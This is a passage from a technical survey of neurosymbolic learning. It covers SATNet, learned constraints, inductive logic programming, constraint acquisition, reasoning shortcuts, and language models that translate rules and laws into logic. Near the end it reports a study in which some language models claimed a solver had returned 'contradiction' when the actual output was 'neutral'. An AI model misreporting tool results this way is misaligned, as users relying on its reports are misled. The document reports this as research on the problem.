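They also proposed a much easier test, in which a classifier reads one digit and the SATNet layer has to switch on the matching one of ten outputs. Some settings did no better than chance. Careful tuning, which included making the classifier learn more slowly than the SATNet layer, raised accuracy to 99%.

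In *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021) fixed the failed runs by correcting a bug in the gradient calculation and changing how the program returned its readings of the given cells. With the leaked labels, the corrected version solved 66.5% of visual puzzles. They then came close to that figure without the leaked labels by training in stages.

First, a clustering program sorts the digit pictures into nine groups by appearance, and a small classifier learns to reproduce the groups. The groups were about 96% accurate in the main experiment, but nothing yet shows which digit each group contains. The SATNet layer then trains with a loss that allows any one-to-one matching between groups and digits. The puzzle solutions give the digits in the empty cells, so the matching that fits them best identifies the digit for each group. At this point the system filled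 in only 22% of cells correctly, but that was enough to find the matching. The program then keeps that matching and trains the whole system in the ordinary way. The trained system solved 64.8% of puzzles, including a small gain from an extra layer that Topan and colleagues added at the end.

This repair requires knowing that there are nine kinds of symbol. It failed when the clustering was less than about 88% accurate, which happened in four of ten runs. The repair suits handwritten digits because pictures of the same digit look alike. Pedestrians and traffic lights in street scenes would be harder to group without labels.

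### Learning constraints a solver can use

SATNet stores the rules it learns as a table of weights that is hard to read. In *Neuro-symbolic Learning Yielding Logical Constraints*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) train a network and learn explicit constraints at the same time, which they then give to an ordinary solver.

They use cardinality constraints, which limit how many variables in a set can be true. In Sudoku, for example, exactly one of the nine variables for "this cell of the top row contains a 5" must be true. The whole game needs only 324 such constraints, compared with at least 8,829 clauses. The system represents each constraint by a row w, which has a 1 for every variable in the set and a 0 for the others, and a total b. If v lists the values of all the variables in an example, the loss for the constraint is

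(w · v − b)²

Each round of training has four steps.

1. The network predicts the symbols in the pictures.
2. The program adjusts the rows and totals to fit those predictions and the known solutions.
3. It corrects the predictions, balancing how well they satisfy the current constraints against how far they move from the network's output.
4. The network trains on the corrected symbols as if they were labels.

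This resembles abductive learning, except that the rules change along with the network.

The main danger is that the program will learn constraints that are true but useless. "The top row contains between zero and nine 5s" is always true but does not help solve a puzzle. The squared loss discourages such loose ranges because it is lowest when the count is the same in every example. Many rows could also converge on the same constraint. To prevent this, Li and colleagues start each row at a different random point and penalise it for moving far away, which keeps each row in its own region (the trust region).

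The entries of w must end up as exact zeros and ones, but the program has to change them gradually. For each entry u, the method adds the penalty t(u − u²), which is zero at 0 and 1 and largest at 0.5. This penalty makes the problem harder to solve, so at each step the program replaces it with a straight line with the same slope at the current value of u, a technique called difference-of-convex programming. The slope is t(1 − 2u), which pushes an entry of 0.8 up towards 1 and an entry of 0.3 down towards 0. The program raises t until every entry is 0 or 1.

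Li and colleagues tested the system on the original SATNet puzzles, without the leaked labels, and on a harder set with fewer given digits. The table shows the percentage of puzzles for which the system both read the pictures correctly and found the correct solution.

| Method | Original puzzles | Harder puzzles | Trained on original, tested on harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATNet with clustering | 67.3 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
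| Recurrent transformer | 90.5 | 65.7 | 21.3 |
| Learned constraints | 95.5 | 93.1 | 93.9 |
| Same, no trust region | 0.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Same, no penalty on fractions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

After redundant constraints were removed, the remaining learned constraints matched the 324 rules of Sudoku exactly. This explains why the system did equally well on unfamiliar puzzles, since a solver with the right rules works regardless of how many digits are missing. The recurrent transformer, a neural network that stores the rules in its weights, lost most of its accuracy on these puzzles.

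A second experiment used street images from the KITTI collection, with labels for the planned route but not for obstacles. The method's planned routes hit an obstacle in 32.8% of cases, compared with 36.8% for the best purely neural system and 28.3% for a system trained on labelled obstacles. The method's collision rate was therefore about midway between the other two, though none of these systems would be safe to drive with.

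Sudoku suits this method unusually well because all its rules fix an exact count. The driving rule is harder to learn because one or both of "pedestrian" and "red light" can be true when a car stops, so the squared loss has no single total to fit. A designer can add an auxiliary variable a and require pedestrian + red light + a = 2, where a makes up the difference when only one of them is present, but the designer has to recognize that the extra variable is needed. The solver can also be slow, and took more than two hours for some inputs on a map of 20 by 20 squares.

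### Inductive logic programming with networks

Inductive logic programming learns first-order rules, which apply to any objects that meet their conditions. Given background facts and positive and negative examples, it searches for rules that, together with the facts, entail every positive example and no negative one. Traditional systems need few examples, but a wrong label can cause them to learn the wrong rules, and they cannot work directly with images.

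Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, made the search differentiable. Their system generates candidate rules from a template that fixes the shape of a rule but not its predicates, such as

target(X, Y) ← p(X, Z), q(Z, Y)

If the target is "grandparent", filling both slots of the rule template with "parent" gives the right rule. With two predicates to choose from, the template allows four candidate rules, and with 20 it allows 400. Each candidate has a weight, and the strength of the system's conclusions depends on these weights. Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss, which *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* describes as the negative log-likelihood of the examples' labels. A wrong label then shifts the weights slightly instead of ruling out the correct rule.

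The system trains by gradient descent, so a neural network can supply its facts. However, Gao, Soldà and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* that earlier systems of this kind relied on symbolic labels for the images. The same kind of help made SATNet's visual result misleading.

Newer systems also try to do without templates. *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (2021) gives dNL-ILP as an example, which learns the conditions of a rule directly. In *ANDRE* (2026), Sharifi, Wei and Fallah use attention, which learns how much weight to give each input, to decide which conditions to join with "and" or "or". In their experiments, ANDRE recovered correct rules more reliably than earlier differentiable systems when a moderate share of the labels was wrong.

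Gao and colleagues' system, γILP, learns rules from images without labels for the objects in them. A pretrained encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, and a clustering step groups similar images. The system then lists every condition that a rule could contain. Three variables form six ordered pairs, so four relations between pairs of objects give 4 × 6 = 24 possible statements, or 23 without the one to be predicted.

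A network then selects among these conditions. In each layer, a unit multiplies its inputs by weights that add up to 1, subtracts a fixed threshold d, sets any negative result to zero and divides by 1 − d. With weights of 0.5 on two conditions and a threshold of 0.5, the output is 1 if both conditions are true and 0 if only one is, so the unit behaves like "and". After training, the program forms a rule from the conditions with large weights. Where the data contain no named relations, γILP creates placeholder relations, and a language model suggests names for them based on the images they apply to.

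### Errors in perception

Another approach learns the concepts first and then searches for rules. In *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning*, Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe (2026) trained a network to describe the objects in computer-generated scenes, using labels for only some of the 70,000 images. They then tested whether Popper, an inductive logic programming system, could find three rules from the network's descriptions.

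| Rule to find | 1% of labels | 25% of labels | 75% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scene contains a yellow sphere | found | – | – |
| It contains a large blue sphere and a small yellow one | not found | about the limit | – |
| A blue sphere is in front of a yellow cube | not found | not found | found |

A dash marks combinations that Tiwari and colleagues do not discuss. They state that learning the second rule required more than 25% of the labels. With 1% of the labels, the network named 71% of shapes correctly but only 22% of colours. Popper could still find a rule about one object, but finding a rule about two objects and their positions required nearly every description to be right. A few labels can therefore be enough to learn simple rules, but more complex rules require more labels.

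A network can also learn a concept from a rule that uses it, but the concept may not work in a harder search. *XLOG* (Dubrovin, Pospelov and Sabitov, 2026), a company technical report, describes a system that learned when two people in a video are close together without any distance labels. It did as well as a hand-set distance threshold at predicting an event at each moment. But when the researchers used the concept in a search for rules about how events begin and end, the result did not hold up in cross-validation, and the chosen rule failed on videos kept fully separate from the training data.

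### Constraint acquisition

Constraint acquisition learns rules by asking whether examples are allowed. The learner starts with a list of every constraint that might apply and tests each one on an example that breaks it. For instance, to test whether two Sudoku cells must differ, the learner fills both with 5 and leaves the rest of the grid empty. If told that this is not allowed, it keeps a constraint on those cells; otherwise, it removes the candidate from the list.

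The answers traditionally come from a person, who cannot answer thousands of questions. In *Learning Symbolic Constraint Representations from Examples*, Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues (2026) replace the person with a transformer trained to classify complete and partial solutions as valid or invalid. Their learner, FastCA, uses more questions than other systems but needs less time for each. For Sudoku, it needed about 18,000 questions and 395 seconds, while an older learner, QuAcq, needed 9,000 questions and 3,298 seconds. Another learner, GrowAcq, was faster than both, at 166 seconds. FastCA provably finds a set of constraints equivalent to the true set if every answer is correct and the starting list contains the right constraints.

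The list for Sudoku contains 19,440 candidate constraints, six possible comparisons for each of the 3,240 pairs of cells. Including constraints on three cells would add 85,320 groups of cells, each with its own set of possible relations.

The transformer's accuracy depends on its training examples. On Sudoku, a transformer trained on 5,000 complete solutions and 5,000 invalid grids classified other complete grids almost perfectly. But FastCA queries the transformer about partial grids, and with this version FastCA's precision fell to zero on all ten test problems. The best version of the transformer gave perfect or nearly perfect results on most of them, including Sudoku.

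That version had an advantage, however, because its training examples showed permitted and forbidden values for exactly the variables that each true constraint connects. In the main test, the examples covered 80% of the permitted combinations. Preparing them requires already knowing which variables each constraint involves. A version trained on a mixture of complete and partial solutions, which requires less knowledge, reached 94% precision on Sudoku.

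### What the designer still supplies

None of these methods starts from nothing. The table lists what the designer decides before training begins.

| Method | Symbols | Form of the rules | Help with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATNet | all variables and their possible values | maximum number of clauses, auxiliary variables | digit labels or accurate clusters |
| Learned cardinality constraints | all variables and their possible values | counts over sets of variables | none beyond the labelled solutions |
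| Differentiable inductive logic programming | predicates | templates | labels for the images |
| γILP | number of variables or clusters | conditions on one or two objects | pretrained encoder |
| Constraint acquisition | variables and their possible values | list of permitted relations | not designed for images |

Learning rules from data still requires prior knowledge, because someone has to choose the language in which the rules are written. Choosing a language takes less expertise than writing every rule, but it limits which rules the system can find. If the language has no symbol for "emergency", for example, the system cannot learn the emergency exception to the driving rule. A richer language is more likely to include the right rule, but it also includes more wrong rules that happen to fit the examples.

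### Wrong concepts with wrong rules

When a system learns both the concepts and the rule, errors in one can cancel out errors in the other. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, call this a joint reasoning shortcut. If the rule were fixed, wrong concepts would have to fit it, but a system that learns the rule can change it to suit them.

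The main example is a system that is given two digits and must determine whether their sum is odd. Each training pair has two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one. The system can fit all of these pairs by coding each digit as 1 if it is odd and 0 if it is even, then subtracting the second code from the first.

| Digits | Concepts learned | First minus second | Correct label |
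|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 (even) |
| 3 and 5 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 (even) |
| 3 and 4 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 (odd) |
| 4 and 3, not in training | 0, 1 | −1 | 1 (odd) |

The learned concepts do not identify the digits and the learned rule isn't addition, but the system still gets every training example right. It fails only when an even digit is followed by an odd one.

A system that has to learn the rule can take many more shortcuts. For the same task with digits from 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues report 64 shortcuts when the rule is known and about 100,000 when it is not. They do not count solutions that only rename or reorder the concepts, as long as the rule reverses the change. Their theorem about tasks without shortcuts also covers learned rules. In such tasks, a system that fits the data perfectly learns the right concepts and the right rule, apart from such renaming or reordering.

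Ordinary digit addition has a count of zero, and experiments agree with the theory. On this task, Deep Symbolic Learning, which learns concepts together with a truth table, had an F1 score of 0.98 on the digits and 1.00 on the rule. When the labels indicated only whether the sum was odd, it still scored 0.94 on the labels, but only 0.07 on the digits and 0.52 on the rule. It used only about two of the ten digit values, as one would expect if it had learned "odd" and "even". DeepProbLog, which was given the correct rule, scored 0.43 on the digits. The rule helped, but even with it the labels held too little information to determine the digits.

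Visual Sudoku probably avoids much of this problem because its solutions are made of digits, so the labels use the same symbols that the network has to recognise in the pictures. A label such as "odd" or "stop" gives much less information about the concepts behind it.

Labelling the concepts may not be enough to recover the rule. Suppose the network reads every digit correctly. The training pairs still fit two rules: the sum is odd if exactly one digit is odd, or the sum is odd if the first digit is odd and the second is even. These rules differ only on pairs with an even first digit and an odd second digit, such as 4 and 3. Bortolotti and colleagues tested this with a concept bottleneck model, a network that predicts concepts and then derives the label from them. The table gives the model's F1 score on the labels.

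| Additional training | Familiar kinds of pair | Even digit first, odd second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Rule trained on the true digits | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Labels for all digits | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Even with both, the learned rule scored only 0.69 on the new kind of pair when tested on the true digits, and the score varied widely between runs. Methods that reduce shortcuts when the rule is fixed, such as reconstructing the input or encouraging the network to use all concepts, did not improve the concepts or the rule here. Contrastive learning, which trains a network to treat altered copies of an image alike, stopped the network from merging different digits but did not make it identify them correctly.

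Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023) prove in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision* that learning from final answers can still succeed when the rule is unknown, provided the set of candidate rules is unambiguous and the classifier's error stays within a bound. The candidates must be unambiguous because a learned rule can hide an error that ordinary addition would expose. If every training example is a pair of 3s labelled 6, and the candidates include "add the digits and subtract 2", a network can read each 3 as a 4 and still fit every label, since 4 + 4 − 2 = 6. Removing that candidate exposes the mistake, but knowing to remove it requires prior knowledge.

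## Using foundation models to supply symbols and rules

A foundation model is a large network trained on broad collections of text, and often images. People apply it to a new task by describing the task in a prompt. It can read the symbols from an input and write the rules that connect them, which would otherwise require a designer or training.

### Reading symbols without training

In the driving task, a program could send each dashboard picture to a foundation model, ask whether it shows a pedestrian or a red light, and apply the driving rule to the answers. This involves no training, so the rule doesn't affect how the model interprets the picture. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, a 2025 position paper by Stein, Velingker and colleagues, calls this neurosymbolic prompting and argues that it avoids the main drawbacks of training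 from final answers.

Stein and colleagues compared 11 prompted models with two trained systems, Scallop and ISED, which learn their symbols from rules and final answers. The prompts contained two to nine solved examples. The table gives the share of correct final answers for the best system of each kind.

| Task | Best trained system | Best prompted model | Lead of trained system |
|---|---|---|---|
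| Sum of five handwritten digits | 0.975 (Scallop) | 0.860 (GPT-4o) | +0.11 |
| Handwritten formula with three digits | 0.966 (Scallop) | 0.710 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | +0.25 |
| Plant species from a leaf | 0.823 (ISED) | 0.509 (GPT-4o) | +0.31 |
| Family relationships in a text | 0.400 (Scallop) | 0.790 (Qwen2.5-VL 72B) | −0.39 |
| Questions about geometric objects | 0.750 (Scallop) | 0.900 (Qwen2.5-VL 72B) | −0.15 |

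Small reading errors explain much of the gap on sums. If errors are independent, getting 86% of the sums right requires about 97% accuracy on each digit, and matching Scallop's result requires about 99.5%. Larger models usually read better. Qwen2.5-VL got 7.5% of sums right with 3 billion parameters, 59.5% with 7 billion and 79.0% with 72 billion. But size did not always help. The largest InternVL model got 83% of the sums right but none of the formulas.

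The prompted models lost less accuracy when the images were altered. With 3% random noise, accuracy on the formulas fell by 0.21 for the trained system and by 0.06 for the prompted one. On leaves, it fell by 0.11 and 0.06. The trained systems were still more accurate on both tasks, but on sums, noise too faint to make the digits hard to read made them less accurate than the prompted models. Stein and colleagues conclude that the trained networks had fitted the peculiarities of their datasets.

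A program also applies a rule more reliably than a model reasoning in words. On the family and geometry tasks, Gemini with a program stayed accurate as the problems grew longer, while Gemini reasoning step by step without one fell behind.

### Symbol hallucination

Stein and colleagues then looked at the cases where Scallop was right and Gemini, using a program, was wrong. If Scallop was right in these cases because it read the input better, its symbols should have been correct. They were correct in none of the family relationship cases, 16% of the leaf cases and 14% of the geometric object cases.

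The paper uses the term "symbol hallucination" for cases where the network outputs symbols that do not appear to be in the input and the program derives the right answer from them. In one story, Gemini extracted the relationships correctly, but the program could not derive the answer from them. Scallop incorrectly output that Benjamin was Timothy's son, and the program then produced the right answer.

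Symbol hallucination includes reasoning shortcuts as Marconato and colleagues describe them, in which the true symbols would also give the right answer. It also includes cases where the program is faulty, so that only false symbols lead to the right answer.

The evidence on leaves is weaker than the percentage suggests. The dataset has no annotations for a leaf's margin, shape or texture, so the researchers asked ten people whether Scallop's descriptions were correct. The respondents judged the descriptions wrong 59% of the time for margins, 60% for shapes and 47% for textures. But they often disagreed with each other, and on texture their agreement was barely above chance. They could also judge only what the photograph showed. In another example from the paper, a folded leaf looks oblong, but Scallop calls it elliptical, which is correct for the species. That answer is a mistake only if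 the symbol is meant to describe the leaf as photographed.

These percentages cover only inputs on which Gemini failed, many of which were ambiguous, so they are not evidence that Scallop's symbols are usually wrong.

### Later tests of prompted symbols

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are several generations old, so these results probably understate what the best current models can do. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (Chen, Vergari and Zhao, 2026) reports a related test, but mainly with the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, which Stein and colleagues also used. The paper's system, VLC, prompts the model to list the digits or shapes in a picture and passes the list to a compiled circuit that applies the rule.

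The tasks were adding two numbers, deciding whether a row of binary digits contains an odd number of ones, and checking whether all objects of the same shape have the same colour. The rules stayed the same while the pictures grew from three objects to five and seven. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the tasks.

| Method | Three | Five | Seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | 54.6 | 39.5 | 39.5 |
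| Same, after training on answers for three objects | 93.2 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| Model reads symbols, language model applies rule | 53.2 | 50.5 | 45.9 |
| Model reads symbols, circuit applies rule | 82.7 | 73.5 | 68.2 |
| Same, after training on concept labels for three objects | 95.4 | 86.0 | 78.1 |

When trained on final answers, the model worked only on pictures with three objects. When trained to recognise the concepts, it also worked on larger pictures, but this training requires concept labels. Stein and colleagues expect such further training to be better than prompting alone in many cases.

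A prompted model can reach right answers from wrong symbols. On pictures with seven shapes, VLC got 92.2% of the answers right, but its concept accuracy was only 62.4%. This can happen because some rules give the same answer despite certain errors. For example, misreading two binary digits does not change whether the number of ones is odd or even. The model was not trained to make these mistakes, but a designer who looked only at the answers would overestimate how well it reads the pictures.

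The quality of the symbols also varies greatly with what the images show. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compared concept labels from pretrained vision models with reference annotations. On bird photographs, the best model exceeded 90% on both precision (the share of its labels that were correct) and recall (the share of the true labels that it found). On both measures, the best model scored a little above 67% on celebrity faces and just above 30% on computer-generated shapes.

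*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) uses a foundation model's representation of images to extend an expert's labels to similar images. With expert labels for as little as 1% of the data, its system predicted concepts more accurately than systems that relied on the foundation model alone.

### Translating descriptions into formulas

In all these experiments a person supplied the vocabulary, and Stein and colleagues say that choosing the symbols and program is the main unsolved problem. Language models can do part of this work by translating plain-language descriptions into logic, which is called autoformalization.

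Bortolotti and colleagues measured how well open-weight models do this, using the same 18 tasks as in their tests of faulty formulas. A model whose formula contained a syntax error received the error message and could try again.

The researchers scored each formula by comparing the assignments it permits with those the correct formula permits. Suppose a model translates the driving rule but omits the clause "a red light means stop". Its formula permits five assignments, including all four correct ones. Precision is 4/5 and recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.89. The score counts every assignment equally, so a formula can score close to 1 and still allow the car to drive through a red light.

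The best model, gpt-oss-120b, averaged 0.79, with syntax errors in 7.8% of its formulas. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, averaged 0.71, while the previous generation's 27-billion-parameter model scored 0.04. Across all models, detailed task descriptions raised F1 from 0.33 to 0.46. Models also scored higher when they wrote Python code for a constraint library (0.58) than when they wrote the numerical format that solvers read (0.36).

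Results on other material varied widely. The model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.96 on puzzles generated from formulas, but 0.32 on combinatorial problems from various sources.

To test downstream performance, Bortolotti and colleagues used detailed descriptions, Python output and prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. In this setup, gpt-oss-120b produced usable formulas for all 18 tasks, and 16 of the formulas permitted exactly the right outputs. Olmo 3 (32 billion parameters) got 11 exactly right and failed to produce a usable formula for six tasks. Qwen3 (8 billion) got ten exactly right and failed on seven. Semantic probabilistic layers built from the usable formulas scored on average within 0.03 F1 of layers built from the expert's formulas.

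This makes knowledge much easier to state, since someone who can describe a rule precisely no longer needs to know how to write it in logic. The result is still a formula that an expert can read and correct. But the experiment gave the models the variables and detailed descriptions that already settled much of what the rules should be.

### Adding rules to an existing program

A language model can also extend a program that already works. Eiter, Higuera Ruiz and Oetsch (2026), in *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering*, developed a method for programs that answer questions about pictures. When the program fails on an example, the method goes through these steps:

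1. The language model sees the existing rules, the example and the expected answer, and proposes several sets of new rules.
2. A solver runs the program with each proposal.
3. If the solver reports a syntax error or a wrong answer, the language model receives that result and revises the proposal.
4. The program keeps a proposal only if it also gives the right answers on the examples it has already used.

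The last step is needed because a new rule can solve one example but conflict with rules that solved earlier examples. The solver also catches rules that are too narrow. In one case, a rule for checking whether an object has a given property worked only if the object was burnt.

To test the method, Eiter and colleagues took correct programs of 56 to 72 rules and deleted every rule for one operation, such as counting. The language model then had to restore the rules from at most ten examples. The scenes and questions were already in symbolic form, so errors in reading pictures could not affect the results.

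Gemini 3 Pro restored all nine operations tested on computer-generated scenes, with 100% accuracy in all five runs. On questions about real photographs, its average accuracy was at least 98.9% for every operation. It did worse on transit maps, reaching 100% on seven of 11 operations but only 86% on finding adjacent stations, with a standard deviation of 23 points between runs. Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, had no result for nine of the 11 map operations.

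Ten examples are far fewer than the thousands that many rule learners need, but the language model also had substantial help from the rest of the program, which showed how its rules worked, and from a person's written explanation of every symbol. The full test set probably also included many questions that did not involve the missing operation, which would raise the percentages. Eiter and colleagues did not test programs that already contained wrong rules.

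### Plausible rules that are wrong

Laws and regulations are a harder test, because they leave much unsaid and rarely come with a correct formula for comparison. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes four attempts to have a language model translate legal statements into code. People accepted three wrong translations as correct. A rule about the distance between a satellite and the International Space Station measured distance along the Earth's surface and ignored altitude. Another contained a check that was always true. The model also tended to leave out time limits unless asked for them. It corrected its mistakes within two or three rounds once they were pointed out. Four statements are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a wrong rule can run without any sign of trouble.

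Language models also add assumptions that are not in the source text. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, models introduced obligations and assumptions about harm. Some also claimed that a solver had returned a result such as "contradiction", when running the code returned "neutral". A system that relies on a solver therefore has to run it outside the language model and read the result directly.

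*Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano, 2026) describes a pipeline that starts from vague goals, such as responding correctly to a sudden obstacle. A language model breaks each goal down into conditions, merges those that overlap and translates them into first-order logic. It also classifies which conditions are necessary and which sets of them are sufficient. Separate checks then test for invalid syntax, contradictions with existing rules and violations of safety requirements. In two driving scenarios, the pipeline produced small sets of rules that it classified as necessary and sufficient. The language model bases that classification on conditions written in ordinary language, so the classification does not prove that the rules achieve the goal.

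### What a solver can check

A solver can check many properties of a proposed rule with certainty, but only those that depend on the formula itself, other formulas or a given set of examples.

| Check | What it can find | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Invalid expressions and undefined symbols | Any well-formed rule |
| Consistency | Rules that contradict each other | False rules that fit together |
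| Trivial rules | Rules that are always true | False rules that exclude something |
| Required properties | Cases where the rules allow what a requirement forbids | Mistakes in the requirement itself |
| Labelled examples | Rules that forbid a correct output | Rules that permit too much |
| Comparison of two translations | Cases where they differ | A mistake that both share |

The test for trivial rules would have caught the always-true check in the legal experiment, but it would have missed the satellite rule, which was consistent even though it measured the wrong distance. Labelled examples can also miss faulty rules. If they show only correct outputs, they can expose a rule that is too strict, but a rule that permits everything will agree with all of them. Finding a rule that is too permissive requires examples of outputs that should be forbidden.

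*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a way to check a translation into logic when no correct formula is available for comparison. A language model translates a rule into logic, turns the formula back into ordinary language, and translates that text into logic again. A solver then searches for a case in which the two formulas differ. If none exists, the formulas are equivalent. Otherwise, a language model identifies the step that went wrong and tries to repair only that step.

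The researchers applied this to 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. A separate language model estimated how far the reconstructed text had drifted from the original. Rules that failed the equivalence check showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift as rules that passed. The repairs worked best when Claude diagnosed the error. When GPT-5.2 did, the diagnoses were unreliable and the targeted repairs no longer outperformed the alternatives.

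Passing the check is encouraging, but Amrollahi and colleagues stress that it does not prove the translation correct. Suppose the original rule lets an ambulance pass a red light in an emergency, but the first translation omits this exception. The reconstructed text and the second formula will omit it too, so the two formulas will be equivalent even though both are wrong.

Using several language models makes shared mistakes less likely. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine models formalise ten provisions of EU law and used a solver to list the cases where any two formalisations give different results. If one version of the driving rule required stopping for a pedestrian or a red light, and another required stopping only for a pedestrian, the solver would report a single pattern, a red light with no pedestrian. The method turns selected patterns into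 short factual scenarios for a legal expert.

Formalisations with very similar structures still disagreed on many cases, so comparing structure alone would not have been enough. Not all the disagreements were simple mistakes. For example, the models split two ways on whether the EU's AI Act prohibits a law enforcement system that uses biometric data to sort people by race, and legal commentators disagree about this too. A solver can find such a case but cannot decide which reading of the law is correct. The comparison also depends on a language model to match the concepts in different formalisations, and Vernie and Grabmair had no way to measure how accurately it did so.

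*GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026) combined language models with human reviewers to formalise the EU's data protection law. Vernie and Grabmair report that most of its failures came from how the models represented the law, and fewer from errors in logic. Automatic checks are weakest at catching such errors of representation.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a system that uses test cases to catch errors in rules written by language models. A rule engine applies the rules exactly, but the rules themselves may be wrong. Experts in the subject therefore write cases with known answers, including unusual ones, and a rule must pass them all before anyone uses it. For the driving rule, one such case would be an ambulance on an emergency call at a red light with nobody crossing. It would expose the missing exception only if an expert thought of it and the vocabulary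 had a symbol for "emergency".
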